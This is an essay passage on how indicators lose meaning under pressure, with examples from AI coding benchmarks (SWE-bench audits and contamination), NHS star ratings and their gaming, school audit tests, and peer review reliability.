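An indicator can stop being useful even if nobody games it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a case in which the true goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which makes large errors more common than a bell curve does but rarer than a power law does. Past a certain threshold, scores differ only because of errors, so a higher score no longer indicates better performance. The organization then needs another indicator to compare the top scorers.

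AI developers face this problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a cleaner version with 500 problems, chosen after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699. The stakes became high because AI companies use coding scores to promote new models and other companies use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

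OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. In the preceding six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

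The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the solution had to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8% of problems, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could fairly solve any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

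The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the problems for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included the software release that introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. This could happen without any developer cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training.

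OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had built it with harder problems in four programming languages, 731 of them in the public set. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

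Like SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro had some tests that were too strict and some problem descriptions that left out requirements or misled the model. Other tests were too lenient, so incomplete fixes could pass. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. The score therefore overstates some abilities and understates others, by amounts that can't be determined from the score alone.

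Replacing a benchmark also makes it harder to see progress over time. A score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified can't be compared directly with 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so the lower number doesn't mean that models got worse. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro for a "clearer signal", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later stopped recommending that benchmark. Anyone who follows each recommendation in turn has two short trends on different scales, neither of them reliable.

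Keeping the same benchmark doesn't guarantee a continuous trend either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, once judged SWE-bench Verified's error rate to be relatively low, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The institute uses 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software that models use to work on them. The same model may therefore score differently before and after the upgrade.

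An organization that retires a benchmark may have an interest in doing so. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make OpenAI's rivals look better, especially developers of open-source models. This doesn't show that OpenAI's reasons were insincere. OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones and later withdrew its own recommendation. But an outside group with no model to sell would be a more credible judge of when to retire a benchmark.

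A second score on a cleaner subset of a benchmark could preserve part of the trend. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail with audit results, checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Without its 82 flawed problems, SWE-bench Verified would have 418 left, and anyone with the old results could rescore past models on them. Developers could also run the old and new benchmarks on the same models for a while to learn how the two scales compare.

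Rescoring would not remove the leaked answers, and it would miss flaws in problems that OpenAI did not audit. The audit covered problems that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad solutions. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept solutions that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

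## Keeping measures for diagnosis rather than reward

A developer who runs a coding benchmark privately to find out where a model fails gains nothing from an inflated score. The temptation to inflate it comes from using the score to sell the model. One remedy is therefore to keep the measures and drop the rewards. A diagnostic measure is one that people use only to learn how work is going, with no pay, promotion, funding or public ranking attached.

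Under Campbell's law, an indicator becomes more prone to corruption the more it is used for decisions. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value once scores became the goal of teaching. He also wanted governments to set up social programs as near-experiments with measurement built in, so that officials could learn which programs worked.

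### Why people doubt the promise

*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) classifies measurement by its purpose. Managers use motivational measurement to change what people do, as with a sales bonus, and informational measurement to learn. Informational measurement works best when it does not change behavior, because the figures then describe what would have happened anyway. Some informational measurement helps improve a process. Frederick Taylor, an early student of factory efficiency, found that laborers moved more coal and ore in a day if they did not lift their maximum load each time. The rest helps coordinate daily work, as when a print shop tracks its stock of paper.

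The same number can be used for diagnosis or reward. A manager who learns that a software project is behind schedule might add staff, change how the company plans its projects, or give the project's leader a smaller raise. The designers of a measurement system can rarely guarantee which of these will happen, especially after the system has run for a while. Staff know this, and Austin argues that unless they trust their managers more than is usual, they will assume the numbers may count against them and prepare accordingly.

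Kaplan and Norton, who introduced the balanced scorecard, compared a company's measures to the instruments in an airplane cockpit. Austin replied that the comparison should include gremlins who control what the instruments show and fear that the pilot will replace them.

People outside an organization can also attach rewards to its measures. In one of his examples, a government grades fruit and vegetables only so that buyers and sellers can trade by telephone without inspecting the produce. Buyers pay more for some grades, so farmers respond to the grading even though the government didn't intend it as an incentive.

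A promise not to reward people on a measure can prevent most of the loss in mission value even if they only partly believe it, provided they care about the mission. Suppose the researcher with 30 hours a week would, if left alone, spend ten hours on each of her three tasks, which produces the highest possible mission value, 9.49. Her manager counts her results and promises never to use the count. If the manager did use it to decide her promotion, each unit of results would bring her a career benefit worth four times its value to the mission. If she is certain the promise is false, she spends nearly 28 hours on results, and mission value falls to 7.38. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that it is false, she spends 20 hours on results, and mission value is 8.94. At one in ten, mission value is 9.36, only about 1% below the maximum. But a researcher who cared only about her career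 would spend all 30 hours on results at any of these odds.

Austin sees two ways to avoid the problem. Either the measures are so complete that nobody can subvert them, or the organization's culture makes it unthinkable to judge people by them. Neither is easy to arrange. In *Purely Informational Measurement*, a later chapter of the book, the software measurement expert Tilford says that separating measurement from motivation would be tremendously successful, but that he doesn't know how to do it.

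Restricting who sees the figures is probably more dependable than promising not to use them for reward. A team can keep its error counts to itself, or the manager who sets pay can receive only totals for groups too large to reveal any individual. This makes the measure less useful, since the manager can no longer see who needs help. Totals also don't protect the head of a department, whose superior can still compare departments.

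### Checking a rewarded measure against an unrewarded one

An organization that wants to keep some rewards can check them with an audit measure, a second, low-stakes diagnostic measure of the same goal that shows whether gains on the high-stakes measure are real. The best-known examples come from American schools. Many states reward or penalize schools for results on state tests, while the federal government runs a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests only a sample of pupils and reports no results for individual schools, so a teacher has almost nothing to gain by preparing a class for it.

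To use NAEP as an audit, a researcher compares gains on NAEP and the state test for the same subject, grade and years. Because the two tests are scored differently, she first converts the gains to a common scale, usually the standard deviation of pupils' scores. If scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations on the state test and 0.1 on NAEP, and the two tests covered the same material, three quarters of the state gain would not reflect better knowledge of the subject.

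The two tests never cover exactly the same material, so some of the gap may be real learning that only the state test measures. The gap can also understate the distortion. If both tests use multiple-choice questions, for example, practice in eliminating wrong answers will raise both scores. The researcher also has to check that similar pupils took the test each year, since schools can raise an average by keeping weak pupils away.

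Texas attracted the most attention because scores on its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), rose so fast. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with results on the national test, NAEP. It found that Texas fourth-graders' math scores rose significantly more on NAEP than those of pupils across the country, but less than on TAAS.

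In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, also published in 2000, Haney used a college readiness test as an audit. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of students passing all three parts of the TAAS test they needed to leave high school rose 20%, while the share passing all three parts of the readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. A fall that steep is hard to explain by teaching alone, and a change in the pass mark or in who took the test could account for some of it. NAEP is a better audit because its sample is controlled.

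The findings were controversial. Haney had been an expert witness in a lawsuit against the Texas test, and Toenjes and Dworkin (2002) challenged his account in *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the work of Klein and colleagues at the RAND Corporation with an earlier report by another RAND team, which had praised Texas's gains on NAEP. But a state can outperform others on the national test even if scores on its own test exaggerate its progress.

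The economist Derek Neal reviewed the wider research in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013). He reports that many studies found that once teachers' rewards depended on a test, scores on that test rose, while scores on low-stakes tests of the same subject rose much more slowly or not at all. Because the tests differ in content, he does not treat this pattern as proof that scores can rise quickly without comparable learning, but he thinks many of the results are hard to explain otherwise.

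### Neal's two tests

Neal argues that the same features make a test good for tracking achievement and easy to coach. Suppose a city gives its fifth-graders a new math test each year, with questions no pupil has tried. If scores rise, either the pupils have improved or the test was easier, and the scores alone can't show which. Test makers therefore repeat some of the previous year's questions, often 20% or more, or try out new questions on pupils beforehand. They also want the repeated questions to be a miniature version of the whole test, so a teacher who obtains last year's paper has excellent practice material.

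Repeating fewer questions doesn't solve the problem. Test makers keep the questions that behave consistently across pupils of different abilities, so question writers have a reason to return to formats that worked before. Teachers can then drill pupils in those formats.

Neal's example of coaching comes from the exam for American public accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the accountants' institute introduced a new computer format but did not significantly change the content, and the pass rate dropped by more than a tenth in one year. It partly recovered in 2012. The institute maintained that its scoring held the standard constant and that a higher pass rate therefore meant better-prepared candidates. Neal's explanation is that coaching companies had learned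 the old format and then had to learn the new one.

This is plausible, but the other three sections of the exam give reason to doubt it. Their format also changed, as did their content, yet one pass rate fell by less than 1% and the other two by about 5%. If losing a familiar format caused the drop in the regulation section, it should have affected those sections too. Some strong candidates may also have hurried to take the old exam, since the institute announced the content changes more than a year ahead.

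Neal's solution, which The Hamilton Project (2011) had published in outline, is to give two tests. A conventional test tracks achievement over time, and nobody uses it to judge teachers. A second test decides teachers' rewards. Its questions are new every year, vary widely in format, and are not tried out beforehand. Its results therefore can't be compared across years, but they only need to rank pupils who took the same paper. In a scheme that Neal devised with Gadi Barlevy, officials group pupils who started at a similar level and rank each group by final performance. They can then reward teachers whose pupils ranked well in their groups.

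The ranking would be less reliable for any one pupil than a conventional score. Neal thinks this matters less when judging teachers, because chance differences partly cancel out over many pupils. He compares the method to professors writing a new exam each year and grading on a curve, so that students gain little from studying old papers. The method shares some of its logic with unpredictable assessment, but it keeps the syllabus fixed and changes only the questions.

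Using two tests doesn't stop schools from neglecting what neither test covers. Neal accepts that parents also want schools to help children develop socially and emotionally, and he would add other forms of evaluation, such as classroom observation. The audit test also has to stay free of stakes. An official who sees a school do well on the incentive test and badly on the audit test will want to ask its principal about it, which gives the principal a reason to care about both. A sampled test like NAEP avoids this problem because it produces no results for individual schools. To keep an audit measure reliable, an organization may have to collect too little data to judge any individual unit.

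### What happens when nothing depends on the measure

A diagnostic measure helps only if people act on it. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital, did not try to hide the very high death rate in its children's heart surgery unit, but having the figures was not enough to correct the problem. The public inquiry that followed the scandal did not blame bad or uncaring people.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes a controlled experiment in Wisconsin, led by Judith Hibbard, using a report that ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. One set of hospitals had its results widely publicized, a second received them privately, and a third received no report. The hospitals with public results made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups, which suggests that professional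 pride alone was not enough to make private reports work as well as public ones. The managers were protecting their hospitals' reputations rather than responding to lost business, since patients did not move to better hospitals.

A comparison of New York and Scotland fits this result. New York published death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon, identified the hospitals with unusually poor results, and by 1992 had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any American state. Hospitals not identified as poor performers mostly ignored the data. Publication also gave surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases. Scotland circulated clinical comparisons that it explicitly said were not a league table, and hospital staff rarely used them. However, the Scottish data were also of poor quality and hard to interpret, so the lack of consequences may not be the main reason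 staff ignored them.

The example of the researcher shows how much effort an organization can lose by dropping rewards before the mission suffers. If she works h hours on a flat wage and divides them evenly among the three tasks, mission value is 3 × √(h/3), or √(3h). If her manager rewards only results and she works 30 hours, it is √30, so the flat wage is better as long as she works more than ten hours. But if the manager can measure and reward two of the three tasks equally, mission value under rewards is √60, and the flat wage is better only if she works more than 20 hours. When measures cover more of the mission, an organization can gain less by detaching them from rewards and can lose more if people work less.

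### Targets and terror

England's National Health Service (NHS) ran one of the largest experiments in tying rewards and penalties to measures, a regime that *What's measured is what matters* calls "targets and terror". From 2001 the government gave hospitals an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. It extended the ratings to ambulance services in 2002 and ended them after 2005. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Hospitals with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

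Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were using them. In March 2003, hospitals in England reported that almost nobody had waited more than 12 months for planned admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and none of those three governments published such ratings.

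Bevan and Hood also documented many kinds of gaming and neglect:

- Some emergency departments made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This could delay ambulances that other patients needed.
- A target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours. In response, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
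- Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured waiting times.
- One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.
- Nine hospital trusts (the organizations that run NHS hospitals) improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, but others looked deliberate.

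The government relied heavily on data from the organizations it was rating and had no systematic audit. Bevan and Hood compare this to turning a blind eye, since ministers also benefited from good figures. Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the reported improvement was real.

A patient survey provides a rough check on emergency departments' reported waiting times. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of their patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96%, and 77% of patients reported being seen in time. Patients may have started counting from a different moment than the hospital did, so the gap doesn't prove misreporting. The eight-point rise in patients' reports suggests that waits did get shorter, though the official figures overstated how many patients were seen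 in time.

### One ambulance target in four countries

All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same ambulance target, to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Only England made it part of a public rating. England and Wales set the target for 2001, and Northern Ireland and Scotland set later dates. Bevan and Hamblin found that only England met it, while the other three countries each reached less than 60% of these calls in time. When Wales kept missing the target, its government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. The Welsh service missed those targets too, even though it spent more per person than rural services in England.

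The English figures also show what the ratings left out. Life-threatening calls are category A, serious calls are category B, and the rest are category C. The table gives the number of ambulance services that met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 afterward. The ratings first covered 2001–02.

| Standard | Place in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
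| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target, later changed | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

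The services improved most on the target that was hardest to meet and counted heavily, and made no progress on the standard that the ratings ignored. The number of services that met the lesser target fell from 18 to 11 in two years, even before the government changed that target in 2004. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when tasks need the same ambulances and crews.

Some of the improvement was false. The health inspectorate plotted the number of calls at each response time. Normally this number declines unevenly as times get longer, with no unusual change at eight minutes. In about a third of the services, records showed signs that staff had "corrected" the times, and in some the number jumped just below eight minutes and dropped just after it. Inspectors used the calls recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, then compared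 the prediction with the number recorded. They estimated that even the largest corrections had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported improvements since 1999 were as large as 20%.

That estimate covers only altered times. Each service also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion put in that category varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Services also started the clock at different moments. A later audit found inaccurate response times in six of the 31 services.

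The government had justified the eight-minute response target by arguing that faster responses to heart attacks could save lives. Bevan and Hamblin suggest checking response times against an outcome, the proportion of patients whose heartbeat returned after cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this proportion did not, the improvement would be suspect. They found no such check in the star ratings. Inspectors reported an attitude that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

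The comparison between countries also can't show which part of the English regime worked, because published ratings both damaged reputations and threatened chief executives' jobs. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland later caught up with England by strengthening accountability against targets, which makes an explanation specific to England less likely. Bevan helped develop the star ratings while working at the inspectorate, which may have inclined him to see them as effective, although he also did much to document their gaming.

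LSE concludes that targets with sanctions work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example, but the altered records show that even those need independent checks. Bevan and Hamblin make a stronger claim, that people are unlikely to take a system seriously if it gives nobody a reason to game it. This probably goes too far for work that people already want to do well, but it fits the ambulance services outside England.

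### Taking the stakes away

The clearest test of diagnostic measurement is to remove an existing reward and keep the measure. Wales stopped publishing school league tables after it gained control of its schools, while England continued. According to LSE, researchers from Bristol compared exam results at age 16 in the two countries and concluded that the change made grades in Wales worse. But England's tables were based on exam results, so its schools still had reason to coach pupils for the exams. The study is therefore stronger evidence that publishing tables raises exam grades than that it raises learning. A test with no stakes in either country could help separate the two effects.

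In 2004 the British government began paying family doctors' practices for meeting indicators of good care, and in 2014 England stopped paying for some of them. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used data from 2,819 English practices to compare 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them. Performance on all 12 fell immediately, while the other six changed little.

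The size of the fall depended on the kind of indicator. In the first year, the recorded rate of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure was 62 percentage points below the earlier trend, while the rate of thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid was 12 points below. Doctors have to record advice themselves, so many may have kept giving it without recording it, or may previously have ticked the box without saying much. Laboratory results enter the records automatically, so the drop in testing suggests that some patients really received less care.

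Removing the payment also made the measure less informative. Before 2014 the records may have overstated how much lifestyle advice doctors gave, and afterward they were probably too incomplete to show it. An organization that drops a reward may therefore need to pay for data collection, or use figures the work generates automatically, like laboratory results.

### Believing in an unrewarded measure

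Even if people trust the promise and keep working hard, they can still mistake the measure for the mission, because the presence of a measure is enough to cause surrogation. The experiment in *Surrogation* that found this also supports the theory that substituting the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the underlying goal in mind.

If so, staff with little time to think are probably most at risk, such as a manager who glances at a dashboard between meetings. Not tying pay to the measures may even make the dashboard more persuasive, because nobody suspects the numbers. The evidence comes from an experiment, and people who see the results of their work every day may be harder to mislead. Still, using a measure for diagnosis rather than reward doesn't by itself remind people what it is supposed to diagnose.

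Keeping a measure for diagnosis also does not change who rises in the organization, since a promotion committee with no formal access to the figures may still remember who had the good ones. It protects best against deliberate gaming and against shifting hours toward whatever earns a bonus, provided that people believe the figures will not be used for rewards. Removing rewards is safest when staff care about the mission and the measure covers only a small part of it. When a measure covers most of the mission and staff have been neglecting it, as with the ambulances, it is probably better to keep the stakes and pay for an independent audit.

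## Judgment by trusted reviewers

An audit can show that a reported gain is false, but not whether the work was worth doing. To find that out, an organization can ask people who know the subject to read the work and judge it. Reviewers may see that a researcher chose an unimportant problem, or that an experiment failed for an instructive reason. A count of results would show neither. Supervisors who weigh a scorecard also use judgment, but they judge the numbers instead of the work itself.

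Reviewers need the expertise to understand the work, independence from its author and from one another, and time to read it. Those who lack any of these may judge the work by signs of quality such as the author's reputation or the journal's name. The organization is then relying on an indicator again, one it did not choose and may not know about.

Reviewers don't have to be very accurate to protect neglected tasks. Suppose reviewers judge the researcher with 30 hours a week, giving full credit for results and checks but only half credit for asking whether the problem is the right one. If she cares only about their verdict, she spends a little over 13 hours on each of the first two tasks and about 3 on the third. Mission value is 9.13, only 4% below the best possible. Random errors do even less harm to her incentives, because an extra hour of checking still earns the same credit on average.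 Random errors matter much more when an organization uses reviews to decide whom to fund, publish or promote, and most of the evidence concerns these decisions.

### Do review scores predict results?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chooses which research to fund largely by reviewers' scores, which it converts into percentiles, with 0 the best. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* surveys research on whether such scores predict later impact. In the largest study he covers, Li and Agha (2015) counted the papers, citations and patents that followed from each of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

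Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. Without this adjustment, a committee could seem good at judging proposals just by favoring people with long publication lists. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. All the grants were funded, so these differences can't be due to some applicants receiving money and others not.

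Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but from 3 to 20 the scores barely distinguished one grant from another. Across the whole range, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

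These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in score was associated with about ten more citations on average, but a grant's citation count typically differed from the one its score predicted by about 600. An agency that funds thousands of grants can benefit from the average relationship, even though an official choosing between two good proposals learns almost nothing from their scores. Clancy suspects that the two teams also disagree because Fang and colleagues analyzed raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited grants can dominate. He prefers Li and Agha's method, which uses proportional differences, but he thinks both analyses show that the scores are not very informative.

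Neither study shows what happens to proposals that reviewers would normally turn down. A 2009 economic stimulus law provided some evidence by giving the NIH money for projects it would otherwise have rejected. In a 2015 study that Clancy also describes, Park, Lee and Kim found that normally funded projects produced 13% more publications than the stimulus projects. The normally funded projects also had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects.

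All these studies judge reviewers by citations, publications or patents, which are themselves indicators. If a reviewer correctly values a careful but rarely cited check of someone else's result, these studies count the judgment as a mistake. Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no significant relationship between review scores and citations for 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*. In a sample of the reviews, they found that reviewers mostly commented on the soundness of the argument and seldom on the choice of topic. Weak prediction of citations therefore doesn't prove that reviewers overlook value, but it also gives no evidence that they see value that citations miss, which is the main reason to use reviewers.

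### How often reviewers agree

Researchers can measure agreement between reviewers without knowing the true value of the work. The reliability of a single reviewer's scores is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than between reviewers. It ranges from 0, where a score depends entirely on who gave it, to 1, where reviewers always agree.

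Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (National Bureau of Economic Research draft, revised January 2026) brings together 52 published experiments on peer review. One of the starkest results comes from Pier and colleagues (2018), who asked 43 experienced NIH reviewers to score 25 real cancer research proposals. They estimated the reliability of the overall score at 0.00, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.14. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, some after a revision, and the reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included poor proposals.

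Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable, for the same reason that averaging several indicators does. If one reviewer's reliability is r, averaging k reviewers leaves the variation from quality, r, unchanged and divides the variation from error, 1 − r, by k. The reliability of the average is r divided by r + (1 − r)/k, which simplifies to:

pooled reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

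If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.43 and ten reach 0.71, provided that their errors are independent.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, two committees independently reviewed 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, without telling reviewers that a second committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014.

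The conference's figures also give an estimate of a single reviewer's reliability. The two committees' average initial scores had a correlation of 0.575, which is the pooled reliability of one committee. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found that papers at the conference usually had four reviews. With these numbers, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.25 for one reviewer. A committee would need about 12 such reviewers to reach 0.8, three times as many as NeurIPS usually used.

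Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the member called the paper borderline. In 45%, the member stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the member thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

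The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They agreed much more about which papers to reject. If one committee rejected a paper, the other had only a 15% chance of accepting it. Boudreau finds the same pattern across the experiments he reviews, and concludes that peer review filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work.

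Baxt and colleagues (1998) inserted 10 major and 13 minor errors into a fake medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied failed to mention 68% of the major errors, but only 15 recommended accepting the paper. They were better at recognizing that it shouldn't be published than at listing what was wrong with it.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could ask reviewers only to identify the top 20% of applications, then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of grant. A lottery reduces the reward for polishing a sound proposal to please reviewers, but it would give up any ability reviewers have to recognize the very best proposals. Fang and colleagues found that scores did predict citations for those proposals.

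### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers, like indicators, can share the same error, so they can agree closely and still judge badly. Suppose that 20% of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from the quality of the work, 10% from a prejudice that all reviewers share, and 70% from errors specific to that reviewer. The table compares these reviewers with reviewers who have no shared prejudice.

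| Number of reviewers | Share of variation due to quality, no shared prejudice | Agreement, with shared prejudice | Share of variation due to quality, with shared prejudice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With ten reviewers, the prejudiced panel looks more reliable (0.81 against 0.71), but its scores reflect quality less closely, so an organization that checks only whether its reviewers agree would choose the wrong panel.

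A dislike of unfamiliar ideas could be such a prejudice. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) studied a competition for small research grants on endocrine-related disease at a large university. They randomly assigned reviewers from a broad pool of medical researchers to proposals and hid the names of applicants and reviewers from each other. A librarian had assigned subject terms to each proposal, and they measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose with a little novelty and fell sharply for the most novel proposals.

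This doesn't prove bias, because the most novel proposals may have been worse on average, and nobody can make a proposal more novel while keeping its quality the same. But an organization that needs unusual ideas can't count on more reviewers to correct the pattern, since averaging doesn't remove an error they all make. Some funders instead let one official overrule the reviewers.

The random assignment gives firmer evidence about expertise. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it nearly one point lower than the most distant reviewers, a large gap given that scores for the same proposal typically varied by 1.7 points. Boudreau and his coauthors think close experts notice more flaws. Their criticism may well be accurate, but if specialists review one project and generalists another, the first is at a disadvantage even if the two are equally good.

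### Which changes to review have been tested

Boudreau's synthesis covers many attempts to improve peer review, most of them at medical journals. The table lists the main kinds of change.

| Change | Where researchers tried it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a statistician | 115 revised papers at a Spanish medical journal | Reporting quality rose modestly |
| Adding a librarian to check literature searches | 400 submissions to three BMJ journals | No clear gain in reporting, but editors rejected 14 percentage points more papers |
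| Letting editors reject weak papers before review | 351 submissions to *Annals of Neurology* | Average decision time fell from 48 to 18 days, with no detectable loss of quality |
| Discussing proposals in a panel | 65 proposals, each before two Finnish panels | Panels differed widely on 26% of proposals after discussion, but on 14% when researchers averaged the scores from before it |
| Showing reviewers other people's scores | Two Harvard grant competitions, with made-up scores | Only 2 of 761 responses moved away from the made-up scores |
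| Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four | *Journal of Public Economics* | The typical report arrived 12 days sooner, with no measurable loss of quality |
| Paying $250 for a completed review | 715 invitations from *Critical Care Medicine* | Completed reviews rose from 42% to 50% of invitations, with no difference in quality |
| Training, feedback and mentoring | Several medical journals | Little or no improvement in reviews |

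Deadlines and payments changed how quickly and how often people reviewed, but not what they thought of the work. Boudreau concludes that judgments depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. If so, an organization with a limited budget should spend it on finding the right reviewers rather than on training its current ones or giving them longer forms.

The experiments also support collecting scores before reviewers see one another's opinions. The scores shown to reviewers in the Harvard competitions were fabricated, so they carried no information about the proposals, yet reviewers still moved toward them. Scores that converge like this look reliable without being more accurate. Discussion may still help, since one reviewer can point out an error that the others missed. An organization can keep both independent judgment and discussion by recording scores first and asking anyone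 who later changes a score to give the reason.

Few of these experiments measured whether reviewers judged quality correctly, because nobody knew the true quality of the work. For example, the added librarians' reviews may have led editors to reject papers with poor literature searches, or to reject sound papers over minor faults, and the trial did not show which.

### Reviewers' own proxies

In 1982 Peters and Ceci reported an experiment on the influence of prestige. They took 12 articles by psychologists at leading departments, replaced the authors' names and affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them. Three journals noticed. The others reviewed the remaining nine articles and rejected eight.

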